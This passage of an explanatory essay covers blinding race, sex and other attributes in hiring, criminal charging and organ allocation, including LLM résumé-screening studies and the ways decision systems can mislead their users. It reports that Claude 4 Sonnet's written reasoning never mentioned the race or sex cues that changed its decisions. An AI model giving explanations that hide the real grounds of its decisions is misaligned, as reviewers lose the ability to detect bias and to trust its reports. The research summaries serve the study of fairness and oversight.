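The moral case for hiding attributes is that a man can reasonably object if his risk score rises because of what other men have done, even if the scores are right on average. Statistical prediction always judges people partly by others who resemble them, but we may want to forbid using some resemblances because of their history. Hiding attributes also limits what a dishonest designer can do. St George's could not have deducted points for a foreign surname if its program had never received surnames. And a rule against using race is easy to enforce, whereas a rule that allows race only when it helps the disadvantaged requires someone to check every version of the model.

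These considerations seem to justify blinding by default, but not where measurements show that it hurts the people it is meant to help. Many people appear to hold roughly this view. In the randomised studies reported in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) found that members of the public, computer scientists and practising lawyers generally opposed using race or gender to estimate defendants' pretrial risk. Support rose substantially among participants who then read a short passage explaining that blinding could lead to higher detention rates for black or female defendants. The effect was about the same size in all three groups.

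Nyarko and colleagues conclude that people value blinding as a way to protect disadvantaged groups, not as an absolute principle. The results fit that conclusion, but a one-sided passage usually moves opinion toward its side. Participants might have moved back if they had also read about police bias in arrest records. At the least, survey support for blind algorithms may reflect a belief that they help.

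### Language models and anonymised résumés

When a language model reads whole résumés, hiding the name is the obvious precaution, and researchers have recently tested how much it conceals.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 invented résumés without names, written for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes. One version might mention Tamil and classical Indian dance, and another Mandarin and building computers. The models they tested could reliably identify ethnicity and sex, with F1 scores of at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for sex. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

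Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone. Sex took more information to infer, as the worked example suggests. The model's score for sex rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Human volunteers did about as well with the full résumé, so an anonymised file may not be anonymous to a reviewer either.

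The 18 models then chose between résumés or scored them. Versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates did worst. The average gap between the best and worst group was about 6 to 7 percentage points. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, so real résumés would probably reveal less about ethnicity and gender. Some details might also be relevant to the job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. But in a further test of four models, the Chinese-associated version still won most often when the résumés differed only in the language listed and none of the jobs required any of those languages.

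A résumé's wording can also signal gender. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked mostly older models to estimate salaries from résumés with identical work histories. One experiment kept the name, title and pronouns fixed and changed only the descriptions, for example from "people manager" to "technical lead". The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions tested. Deleting the name would not have removed that effect. However, some of the male-coded phrases, such as "business leader", could reasonably suggest a better-paid job.

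Language models can add clues to applicants' gender when they write their résumés. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from the same 30 job-seekers' profiles under male and female names. The researchers then deleted the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared could still tell whether a résumé had been written under a male or female name 88% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 67% for one of the Qwen models, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the signal came from one word, *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a specialist that the models used more often for women. The classifier could barely distinguish résumés written under Turkish names from those written under German names.

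Leininger and colleagues stress that being able to recover an attribute doesn't prove that a decision was biased. A screening model may be able to infer an applicant's sex but not use it in its decision. Their finding does suggest that applicants could take the easy precaution of leaving their name out when they ask a model to write their résumé.

An employer can also tell the model to ignore the attribute instead of hiding it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Racial gaps almost disappeared when the models saw little more than a résumé and the instruction. But when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an order to accept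 only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always in favour of black and female candidates.

The instructions also failed on anonymised résumés. Models favoured résumés that mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black institutions, over those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. Reading the models' reasons would not have helped a reviewer notice the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or sex changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups.

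A form of blinding inside the model did work. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks compared the average numbers for black and white candidates to find the direction in which they differed, and did the same for sex. While the model read a résumé, they moved its numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The directions came from examples that identified race openly, but the method also reduced the bias from college names, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige. The method lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer needs access to a model's internals to use it, and most commercial systems don't provide that access.

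An employer can't correct for bias by assuming its direction. Among the Singapore résumés, those of Chinese and Caucasian men did best, whereas Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favour of black and female candidates. Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on American job postings with names visible, and only one model favoured white-sounding names. The direction seems to depend on the model, the country and the question, so an employer has to test the system it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions.

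### Learning with the attribute, deciding without it

An employer can also train a model with the protected attribute but withhold it when scoring applicants. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose training the model on all the inputs, including the protected attribute, so that it can estimate each input's separate effect. When scoring applicants, they give everyone the same average value for the attribute.

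In the worked example, area made no difference once group is taken into account, so a model trained on both gives area no weight. When group is set to its average for every applicant, all 1,000 score 30% and the gap disappears. The blind model gave weight to area only because area was standing in for group.

Pope and Sydnor find that this method preserves more accuracy than banning every contentious input, because a postcode or credit score can keep whatever predictive value it has apart from the protected attribute. Blinding can reduce accuracy, as it did in a European Commission experiment described in a later section. But the method does not solve the problem with COMPAS, because a man and a woman with the same record would still get the same score, which would be too high for the woman.

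| What the model sees | Average gap in the hiring example | Women's risk of reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute, in training and scoring | 20 points | Can be accurate |
| Never the attribute | 7.2 points | Overstated |
| The attribute in training, one average value in scoring | 0 points | Overstated |

The last design can also miss one kind of bias. If the old recruiters had rejected people for living in the south because they associated the south with group B, the model would learn that area had a real effect on their decisions and would keep that effect. Someone who knows how the recruiters behaved would have to remove area by hand.

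Auditors can use the attribute without giving it to the model. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,800 artificial résumés from US population statistics, so they knew each invented applicant's race and sex and how these related to everything else. They then divided the attribute's indirect effect on a model's score into one part that runs through education and experience and another that runs through name and address. Separating the parts matters because they can cancel out. If women gain three points for their qualifications and lose three because of their names, men and women will have equal average scores, and comparing those averages won't reveal the penalty for names.

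Like Gillis's test, this requires a judgment about which routes are legitimate. Yu and colleagues count education as a legitimate qualification, though they accept that others might classify the inputs differently. Their classification would have favored the employer in *Griggs*, which required a high school diploma for some jobs.

Real employers often lack the data for such an audit because they never asked applicants about race. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, list compulsory collection and disclosure of this information among possible remedies for discrimination by proxy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* would require plaintiffs to show that a less discriminatory algorithm was available, but only if they can get the data to test one. Applicants may reasonably hesitate to tell an employer their race, even if the purpose is to prove that the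 employer ignores it. The employer can reassure them by keeping the answers in a separate file that the auditor can see but the software and the reviewer cannot.

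## Hiding information from the human decision-maker

An employer can also hide information from the reviewer, but someone else must then hold the full file. At an orchestra audition with a screen, the jury hears each musician while an administrator keeps the list of names. In hiring, software can store the complete applications and show HR staff a masked copy, much as Jobindex does for its recruiters. The employer must also decide when reviewers see the rest, since someone will meet the shortlisted applicants at interview.

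Hiding an attribute from reviewers also stops them from noticing what the software does with it. If the ranking puts women near the bottom, a reviewer who can't tell which applicants are women has no reason to object, so an auditor with access to the applicants' gender has to catch the problem.

### Screens and anonymous résumés

The most famous evidence comes from orchestras. Many American orchestras began to have candidates play behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s, and Hertwig and colleagues credit the practice with increasing the proportion of female musicians. They rely on *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), a study of audition records from major US orchestras by the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse. In the raw data, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had drawn in weaker female candidates, so they compared the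 same musicians' results with and without a screen. In that comparison, the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that screens appeared to lower women's chances in semi-final rounds. In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the results were too noisy to support the study's famous figures. Screens may well have helped women, but the study is much weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The growing share of women in orchestras doesn't prove that screens helped either, because the number of trained female players was also growing.

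The French public employment service offered to anonymise résumés for firms that were hiring. Researchers randomly assigned the firms that accepted to one of two groups, which received résumés either with or without names. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that anonymity made these firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. In a 2011 report on the trial, the same team put a minority candidate's chance of an interview at about 1 in 10 with a name on the résumé and 1 in 22 without.

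Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that firms that volunteer for such a scheme may be unusually well disposed towards minority candidates, and hiding the names stopped them from acting on that. The second is that anonymity prevented recruiters from making allowances. A recruiter who sees a North African name on a résumé with two years of unemployment may suspect that discrimination explains part of the gap, and give it less weight. Without the name, the recruiter would not have that reason to discount the gap.

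The self-selection matters for policy because a compulsory scheme would also reach firms that discriminate against minority candidates, where anonymity should help most. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, report that in most field studies of anonymous screening, women and ethnic minorities were often more likely to reach the interview stage. But an interviewer who sees the candidate can still discriminate, so more interviews may not lead to more jobs. To learn whether masking would help, an employer should find out which groups its recruiters favour when they see the names.

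### Masking race in prosecutors' files

Prosecutors in the United States have wide discretion over whether to charge a suspect, and they often decide largely from a written police report. Hiding race in these reports by hand is laborious because the clues are scattered through the text. In 2019 the San Francisco District Attorney's office tried software that did it automatically. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell et al., 2021) describes a similar pilot in a large, unnamed county.

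Their software masked explicit mentions of race, hair and eye colour, people's names, street addresses and neighbourhoods. It also masked the names of police officers, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed. It replaced the names with labels such as "[Victim 1]" so that a reader could still follow who did what. It changed "Black male" to "[race] male" but left "black" unchanged when it described a jacket. The suspect's sex and age stayed visible.

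A prosecutor read the masked report on the first working day after the arrest and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read everything, including photographs and video, and made the final decision. Anyone who changed their mind had to explain why in writing.

To test the masking, a member of the research team who knew the county's reports tried to guess which cases involved a black suspect. The team also ran computer models on the same task. They scored the guesses by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with a black suspect is rated more likely to involve one than a randomly chosen case without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect guessing gives 1.

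| Information available | Guesser | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged offences only | Model | 0.63 |
| Masked report, one case at a time | Person | 0.65 |
| Masked report, choosing between two cases | Person | 0.70 |
| Masked report | Model | 0.75 |
| Full report, without the entry for race | Model | 0.92 |

The person did only slightly better than a model given just the alleged offences, which a prosecutor has to know. But this was one reader, and the other model's higher score suggests that some clues remained that a prosecutor with years of local experience could pick up.

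The effect on charging is harder to judge. Prosecutors completed just over 400 masked reviews and eventually charged 57% of those cases, compared with 52% of cases without a masked review. The rate for black suspects was 52% with masking and 56% without, and for Hispanic suspects it was 68% with masking and 51% without, although the researchers partly inferred who was Hispanic from surnames. The pilot was not a proper randomised trial, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the masked review. After adjusting for the prosecutor, the alleged offence and other differences, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, but their estimate was imprecise. The odds of a charge with masking could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4 times the odds without it.

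They had also found little sign of racial bias in the county's charging decisions over the previous six years. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of what masking would do in an office whose prosecutors are biased.

In their preliminary decisions, prosecutors favoured charging 68% of suspects, but they reversed their decision in about a third of all cases. Removing personal details may have made suspects less sympathetic. Prosecutors may also have expected the full file to contain stronger evidence than it did, or have chosen "charge" when unsure so that they would not later have to explain charging someone they had first wanted to release. If masking did make suspects less sympathetic, it could make charging harsher for everyone while making it more equal.

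#### California makes it compulsory

In 2022, California's legislature unanimously passed a law requiring every prosecutor's office in the state to adopt masked review from January 2025. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), a decision on who pays for this review, describes the procedure. Software can do the masking, or staff who have no part in charging can do it by hand. A prosecutor who doesn't know the masked facts first decides only whether to charge, then reads the full file and chooses the specific charges. The office must record every case in which the two decisions differ, with the reason, and counties must collect these data along with the suspects' race. According to GovTech, the crimes the law exempts include homicide, hate crimes, domestic violence and sex crimes.

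The written record matters because a reviewer who learns someone's race later can still act on it. Uber drivers see a passenger's name only after they accept a ride, but they can then cancel. Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination* that drivers cancelled more often on passengers with names more common among African Americans. Showing the name from the start made little difference. Displaying the passenger's rating in larger type eliminated the racial gap, so making relevant information easier to see can sometimes work better than hiding a name. A California prosecutor can also reverse the blind decision, but has to record a reason. An auditor could then see whether prosecutors in one office kept finding reasons to charge black suspects they had first decided to release.

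The original software relied on rules, such as lists of local street names, that someone had to adapt for each jurisdiction. Its successor, bc2, uses a language model instead. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, found that 29 of California's 58 counties were using bc2 in early 2025, 17 had an alternative, 5 admitted that they were not complying, and 7 did not reply. Prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases that year.

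Walia and colleagues, some of whom built bc2, tested it on 1,067 police reports from across the country. A report failed if a single name, mention of race or description of skin colour remained. With the first version, 30% of reports still contained information that bc2 was supposed to mask, often because the model had missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a black man. After repairs, 3.3% still contained information that the law requires to be masked, rising to 6.7% when locations were counted too. Both later figures may be somewhat low, because the researchers found the faults and measured the improvement on the same reports.

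They also tested how well a model could distinguish white from non-white suspects within the same county. The AUC was 0.82 with the full report. Removing only what the law requires lowered it to 0.70. Also removing locations, hairstyles and eye colour, as bc2 does, lowered it to 0.63. A model given little more than the alleged offence and the county's population scored 0.53. So an office can comply with the law and still leave prosecutors with useful clues about race, most obviously the neighbourhood. These figures are for masking that works perfectly, and they come from models, so experienced prosecutors might do better or worse.

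Masking can't hide what a prosecutor already knows about the county. If most people arrested there are Hispanic, a prosecutor may picture every anonymous suspect as Hispanic. Walia and colleagues point out that this prosecutor would treat all suspects equally but might be too harsh.

The procedure takes time and money. Poggio (2025), in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, reports anecdotal estimates that it adds about 20% to the time prosecutors spend on a case. San Francisco, where the idea was first tried, missed the deadline; its district attorney said the office needed another $1.4 million and about seven more staff. In August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates approved claims by counties and cities for the state to cover such costs.

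Some public defenders object that masking comes too late. Brendon Woods, chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases reaching prosecutors still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods that are mostly black and brown. The objection is sound, since a prosecutor who treats every file alike will pass on whatever bias the police put into the files. But it may not justify showing prosecutors the suspect's race. Some defenders want prosecutors to treat race as a mitigating factor, which would require them to see it, but a prosecutor who sees it could also use it against the suspect.

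A large randomised trial should provide better evidence of the effects. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), which has the same title as the pilot, is the registered plan to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to masked or ordinary review. The main question is whether masking narrows the gap in charging rates between black or Hispanic suspects and everyone else. The researchers also planned to measure the time spent and whether prosecutors charge more people overall, partly because of the worry about lost sympathy. They calculated that the trial would have about an 81% chance of detecting the effect if the gap was 2.75 percentage points and masking removed nearly all of it, so it could easily miss a smaller improvement. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently finished, but gave no results.

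### Leaving the choice to the reviewer

A reviewer could decline to look at a name or photograph, but few organisations encourage this. In a 2021 survey that Fath and colleagues cite, 81% of more than 800 human resources professionals had never worked for an organisation that used blinding at any stage of hiring. Hertwig and colleagues cite three possible reasons suggested by other researchers: people assume they can ignore biasing information, they worry that blinding will keep them from using their experience, and organisations are slow to change.

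Fath and colleagues ran an experiment with 798 people who had made hiring decisions. Each received a checklist of information about applicants for an imaginary job at their workplace. Most items were plainly useful, such as skills and work experience. Two were potentially biasing, either race and gender or a name and a photograph. Some participants ticked what they wanted to see, while others ticked what they wanted to leave out. Half chose for themselves and half for someone else who would screen the applicants.

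On average, participants took the biasing items 22% of the time when they had to ask for them and 32% of the time when they would receive them unless they refused. They chose these items 33% of the time for themselves but only 21% of the time for others, which fits other evidence that people think they are less prone to bias than their colleagues. About 90% of participants took the useful items regardless of how the question was asked.

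Only 17% chose to see race or gender, while 37% chose to see a name or photograph. Many participants seem to have avoided information that looked improper but accepted the same information in a more familiar form.

Fath and colleagues suggest that an employee who is not making the decision should list the available information, and that managers should then request each item they want. Before choosing, managers should consider what information they would give a colleague in the same position. This approach appeals to employers because it leaves managers free to choose, but a manager who wants to see photographs can still ask for them. The participants also filled in a checklist for an imaginary vacancy, so they had no real applicants to be curious about.

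Decision-makers can also choose not to see information they need to correct for bias. Suppose interviewers overrate men by five points, and a man scores 82 and a woman 80. The man's corrected score is 77, so the woman is the better candidate, but a manager can make this correction only by knowing which candidate is a man.

In three experiments, Rabinovitch, Vu and Shalvi (2025, *Bias Is Not Color Blind*) asked 3,621 hiring professionals and laypeople to choose the best candidate. Participants could reveal each candidate's race and gender or leave them hidden, and more than half left them hidden. When the biasing factor was instead something about the situation, such as the time of day of the interview, only 30% left it hidden.

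According to the Amsterdam School of Economics, where the researchers work, the experimenters told participants that the scores were unfair and how to correct them, so confusion doesn't explain the difference. Participants who left the information hidden were more concerned about their image. They had some reason to be, because job seekers judged a manager who looked up gender to be more biased than one who looked up the time of the interview.

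The two studies fit together fairly well, although this seems to contradict the finding that people look at too much information. In both, people were reluctant to ask openly for race or gender. That reluctance protects applicants when the attribute would only prejudice the decision, but harms them when the decision-maker needs the attribute to correct a bias already in the score.

An employer can avoid the problem by having an analyst with the full file subtract the five points from men's scores and pass on only the corrected scores, so the manager doesn't need to know which candidates are men. Where the law restricts adjusting scores by group, as US employment law does, the employer would have to fix or replace the interview instead.

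### Judging before seeing the machine's advice

The employer can also hide the machine's advice until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. This is supposed to give the employer two separate opinions. A reviewer who sees a score of 80 before opening the file may form a judgment that partly copies the score.

A reviewer who sees the AI's assessment first may copy it, then treat their own agreement as support for it. Hertwig and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Koehler and Beauregard in which people received an adviser's numerical estimate either before or after making their own. Those who saw it first tended to incorporate it into their own estimate, and apparently did not allow for this when they judged the adviser. They were more confident in the adviser's estimate than people who had made their own first. Koehler and Beauregard called this an "illusion of confirmation".

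Say a reviewer would have given an applicant 60 on her own, and the software gives 80. If she sees the 80 first, she might settle on 75 and conclude that she and the software nearly agree. If she writes down 60 before seeing the 80, the 20-point gap gives her a reason to look at the file again. Hertwig and colleagues recommend the same precaution between people. When two doctors read an X-ray, the hospital's computer could hide the first diagnosis from the second doctor, so that one doctor's mistake doesn't spread to the other.

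Experiments suggest that the timing of AI advice matters, but that judging before seeing the advice has a drawback. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, with support from a supposed AI system either before or after their own judgment. Incorrect support made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

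Having people judge before they see the AI's advice also reduces the influence of good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Radiologists who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They may have become attached to their provisional readings. They were not slower overall, although a study this small could have missed a modest delay.

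Reviewers may also dislike the arrangement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept a machine's advice, including making them decide first. With 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

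The effect of judging first on accuracy therefore depends on how good the advice is and how well reviewers can tell when it is wrong. If the software is right 95% of the time and reviewers can't spot the other 5%, making them more independent will mostly cause them to reject correct advice. If the software often makes mistakes that a careful reader would catch, the extra independence helps.

The recorded judgments are useful even when they don't improve the reviewer's decision, because they show how often the software's advice changes her mind. The employer can later check some of those changes against what happened. But a reviewer in a hurry can enter a placeholder and wait for the score. Requiring her to justify every change might not help, because she could avoid the extra work by keeping her first answer, or by choosing a first answer she is unlikely to have to change, as some of the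 prosecutors may have done.

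## How a decision system can mislead the people who use it

Recording their own judgment before seeing the software's score can keep reviewers from copying the software's mistakes. This helps much less if someone has already chosen which files the reviewers open and what those files contain.

### Manipulation, error and unintended bias

Suppose a ranking puts women near the bottom. A programmer may have made an error, such as counting every career break twice. The model may have learned from supervisors who underrated women, which would be unintended bias. Or someone may have built the system so that fewer women would be hired. Only the last case is manipulation, but the ranking could look the same in all three.

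The difference matters to anyone who checks the system, because a manipulator who knows what auditors examine can keep signs of manipulation out of that part. The difference can also matter in court. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a 2025 Texas law that makes developers and users of AI liable for discrimination only if they intended it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also aimed to prevent unintended discrimination.

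### What the system controls

Human and machine decisions are hard to separate even without manipulation. Teichman and colleagues point out that when people look up information online before deciding, a search engine partly determines what they find.

A decision system can influence reviewers by controlling what they see. If 1,000 people apply and a reviewer has time for 100 files, the system picks the 100, and she can't object to a rejection she never sees. It also sets the order of the files. If she reads summaries, the system determines what they leave out. "Left her last job after eight months" and "lost her last job when the firm closed" may both be true of the same person, but the first omits why she left. Many systems also give reasons for their recommendations, and a designer who wants to mislead reviewers can make those reasons sound sensible while leaving out the real grounds.

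### Steering an employer with the truth

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that someone can steer a perfectly rational decision-maker using only true information, even if she knows he is trying to influence her. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge wants to decide each case correctly. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order and whom to question, but has to report the full results. He can still get many more convictions than a complete investigation would produce.

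The same numbers apply to hiring. Of 1,000 candidates, 300 are suitable, but the employer can't tell which. It will interview anyone at least 50% likely to be suitable. A software vendor knows which candidates are suitable and earns a fee for each interview. The vendor announces a rule for flagging candidates and follows it.

| Vendor's rule | Suitable people flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is suitable | Interviews |
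|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only suitable people | 300 | 0 | 100% | 300 |
| Also flag three in seven of the others | 300 | 300 | 50% | 600 |
| Flag everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% | 0 |

Under the middle rule, the employer interviews 60% of the candidates, even though it knows that only 30% of all candidates are suitable and knows exactly how the vendor picked which ones to flag. Each interview is still reasonable, because a flagged candidate has a 50% chance of being suitable.

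The vendor can't get more than 600 people interviewed, because only 300 are suitable and they have to make up at least half of those flagged. In general, if a share p of the pool is suitable and the employer requires a probability of at least t, where t is larger than p, the vendor can get at most p/t of the pool interviewed. An employer who insisted on 75% would interview at most 0.3/0.75, or 40%, of the pool.

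The employer gains nothing from the flags. Its 50% threshold implies that it considers a wasted interview as bad as missing a suitable candidate. Without the software, it would interview nobody and be right about the 700 unsuitable people. With the flags, it is right about the 300 suitable people it interviews and the 400 unsuitable people it turns away, which is again 700. If the vendor flagged only suitable people, the employer would be right about all 1,000.

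Checking the rejected files would not reveal the problem either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under the prosecutor's best rule, the judge acquits only when she is certain of innocence. In the hiring version, everyone without a flag is unsuitable, so an employer who rechecked those 400 files would find no errors.

#### What the result depends on

The model assumes that both sides agree on the 30%, that the vendor can't depart from its rule or hide a result afterwards, and that the employer has no other information. In a later review of this research, Kamenica (2019) stresses that it concerns decision-makers who understand how the information is produced and respond to it rationally. A less careful employer could do worse, because if it took every flag to mean "suitable", the vendor could flag all 1,000.

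The model also assumes that an employer will interview a candidate who has exactly a 50% chance of being suitable. This assumption matters little, because the vendor could flag 299 unsuitable people instead of 300 and raise the probability just above 50%.

Steering the employer is harder when the employer doubts that the vendor follows its published rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a case in which the sender may secretly replace the official report with a message of its choice. Suppose the employer sees one candidate at a time and thinks there is a 10% chance that the vendor is flagging everyone. The probability that a flagged candidate is suitable is then 0.3/(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1), or about 47%, and the employer interviews nobody. The vendor would have to announce a stricter rule before the employer would interview any flagged candidates. Certifying that the vendor follows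 its published rule could therefore help the vendor steer the employer.

The vendor also has to know the employer's threshold. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates that aversion. Likewise, a vendor that aimed for 50% would get no interviews from an employer who wanted 55%.

A second source of information helps the employer more directly. Suppose it gives the 600 flagged candidates a short test that 80% of suitable people and 20% of the others pass. Each of the 300 who pass is 80% likely to be suitable, compared with 20% for each of the 300 who fail, so the employer interviews only the 300 who pass. A vendor who expected the test could raise the number of interviews to at most about 433 by sorting candidates into strong and weak recommendations. The vendor must not control the test, so one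 that runs on the vendor's own platform may not count as a second source.

Limits on interview time help too. If an employer can hold only 300 interviews, the vendor has no reason to pad the list with unsuitable candidates, because the fee is the same either way. The employer could also pay a flat fee, or pay only for suitable candidates.

### An age limit in the software

The method in the iTutorGroup case was much cruder. The group's companies hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. EEOC (2023) alleged that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that more than 200 qualified applicants were rejected as a result.

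According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, one of those applicants, a woman over 55, exposed the rule. The software rejected her at once when she applied with her real date of birth. She then ran what was in effect a matched-application test by applying again with a later date of birth, and she got an interview.

The EEOC sued in May 2022, after trying to settle out of court. In 2023 the companies agreed to pay $365,000, which is less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant. They denied all the allegations, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted, and because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the rule existed. The companies had stopped hiring American tutors by then, but if they start again, the settlement bars them from asking applicants for a date of birth before making a job offer.

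The alleged rule did not require machine learning, though people often describe this as a case about artificial intelligence. Anyone who could read the settings would have understood the rule. An interviewer later in the process could have treated every applicant she met fairly without noticing that none of the women were over 55, especially if she met only a few people a week.

### Doctors who changed the data

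In the German transplant cases, the manipulators were the humans in the loop.

Eurotransplant allocates donated organs in eight European countries. BGH (2017), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, explains how Eurotransplant allocated livers. For each liver, Eurotransplant listed possible recipients and ranked most of them by MELD score, a measure of urgency calculated from three blood values. A score of 6 means a 1% risk of dying within three months, and the maximum score of 40 means a 98% risk. Eurotransplant had to offer the liver in list order, even if someone lower down needed it more. The surgeon at the patient's hospital, and then the patient, decided whether to accept it.

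One of the blood values is creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. Dialysis lowers it artificially, so the score uses 4.0 mg/dl, the maximum, for any patient who has had dialysis twice in the week before the test. The standard formula multiplies the natural logarithm of the creatinine level by 9.57, so a patient whose true level is 1.0 gains about 13 points if a doctor falsely reports two dialysis sessions.

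A transplant surgeon in Göttingen arranged for such false reports on six dangerously ill patients in 2010 and 2011. The trial court found no sign that anyone had paid him improperly. He knew that a patient he had pushed down the list might die waiting, but he trusted that another liver would come in time. Prosecutors charged him with attempted manslaughter. The trial court acquitted him in 2015, partly because it did not find that he had intended to kill or injure anyone, and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld the acquittal. Germany has since made it a crime to falsify the patient data used to allocate organs.

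Verrel (2020) observes in *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* that Eurotransplant's software works only with the information hospitals send it. A check on whether Eurotransplant had followed its own ranking would have found nothing wrong. The lawmakers who designed the system had worried about Eurotransplant and the organisation that coordinates donations, but not thought of the hospitals as a weak point.

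#### What the auditors found

An anonymous tip exposed the Göttingen case. Until then, auditors had investigated individual cases only when something prompted them. From autumn 2012 they visited every transplant programme in Germany on a three-year cycle and compared a sample of the data sent to Eurotransplant with the patients' original records.

Verrel reports audit results for 61 liver, heart and lung programmes and 2,153 transplants, nearly all from before the scandal became public. Most programmes had worked correctly. In 23% of programmes and almost 19% of cases, the auditors found violations they classed as systematic. To separate these from honest mistakes, such as two digits swapped in a laboratory value, they considered how many discrepancies a programme had and whether anyone had doctored the records. One heart centre said that giving certain drugs only intermittently was up-to-date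 treatment, but the intervals exactly matched the deadlines for renewing patients' urgent status.

These figures probably overstate how much data doctors falsified. Many of the objections to liver programmes concerned a rule that patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis had to abstain from alcohol for six months before joining the waiting list. The BGH found no medical justification for applying this rule so strictly. Verrel also took part in many of the audits, so he is not a neutral judge of them. Even so, the discrepancies between reports and records are hard to dismiss.

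The damage went beyond the patients who lost their places. DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* reports 459 organ donors in Germany in the first half of 2013, down from between 548 and 667 in the same months of earlier years, and links the fall to the scandal. Donations were already declining, so the scandal may explain only part of the fall.

Prosecutors in Texas allege that a surgeon used false data in the opposite direction, making entries that left his own patients on the liver waiting list but unable to receive offers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*). The patients and other members of their medical teams allegedly didn't know. The surgeon was due back in court in August 2026 (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician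 accused of falsifying patient records*) and is presumed innocent.

### Letting the machine do the cheating

The Göttingen surgeon had to arrange for a specific false statement. In a series of experiments, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found that software can make dishonesty easier by sparing people that step (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025).

In the main task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent per point for whatever numbers they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. In one experiment with 597 people, some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it, which they instructed in one of three ways.

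| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly.

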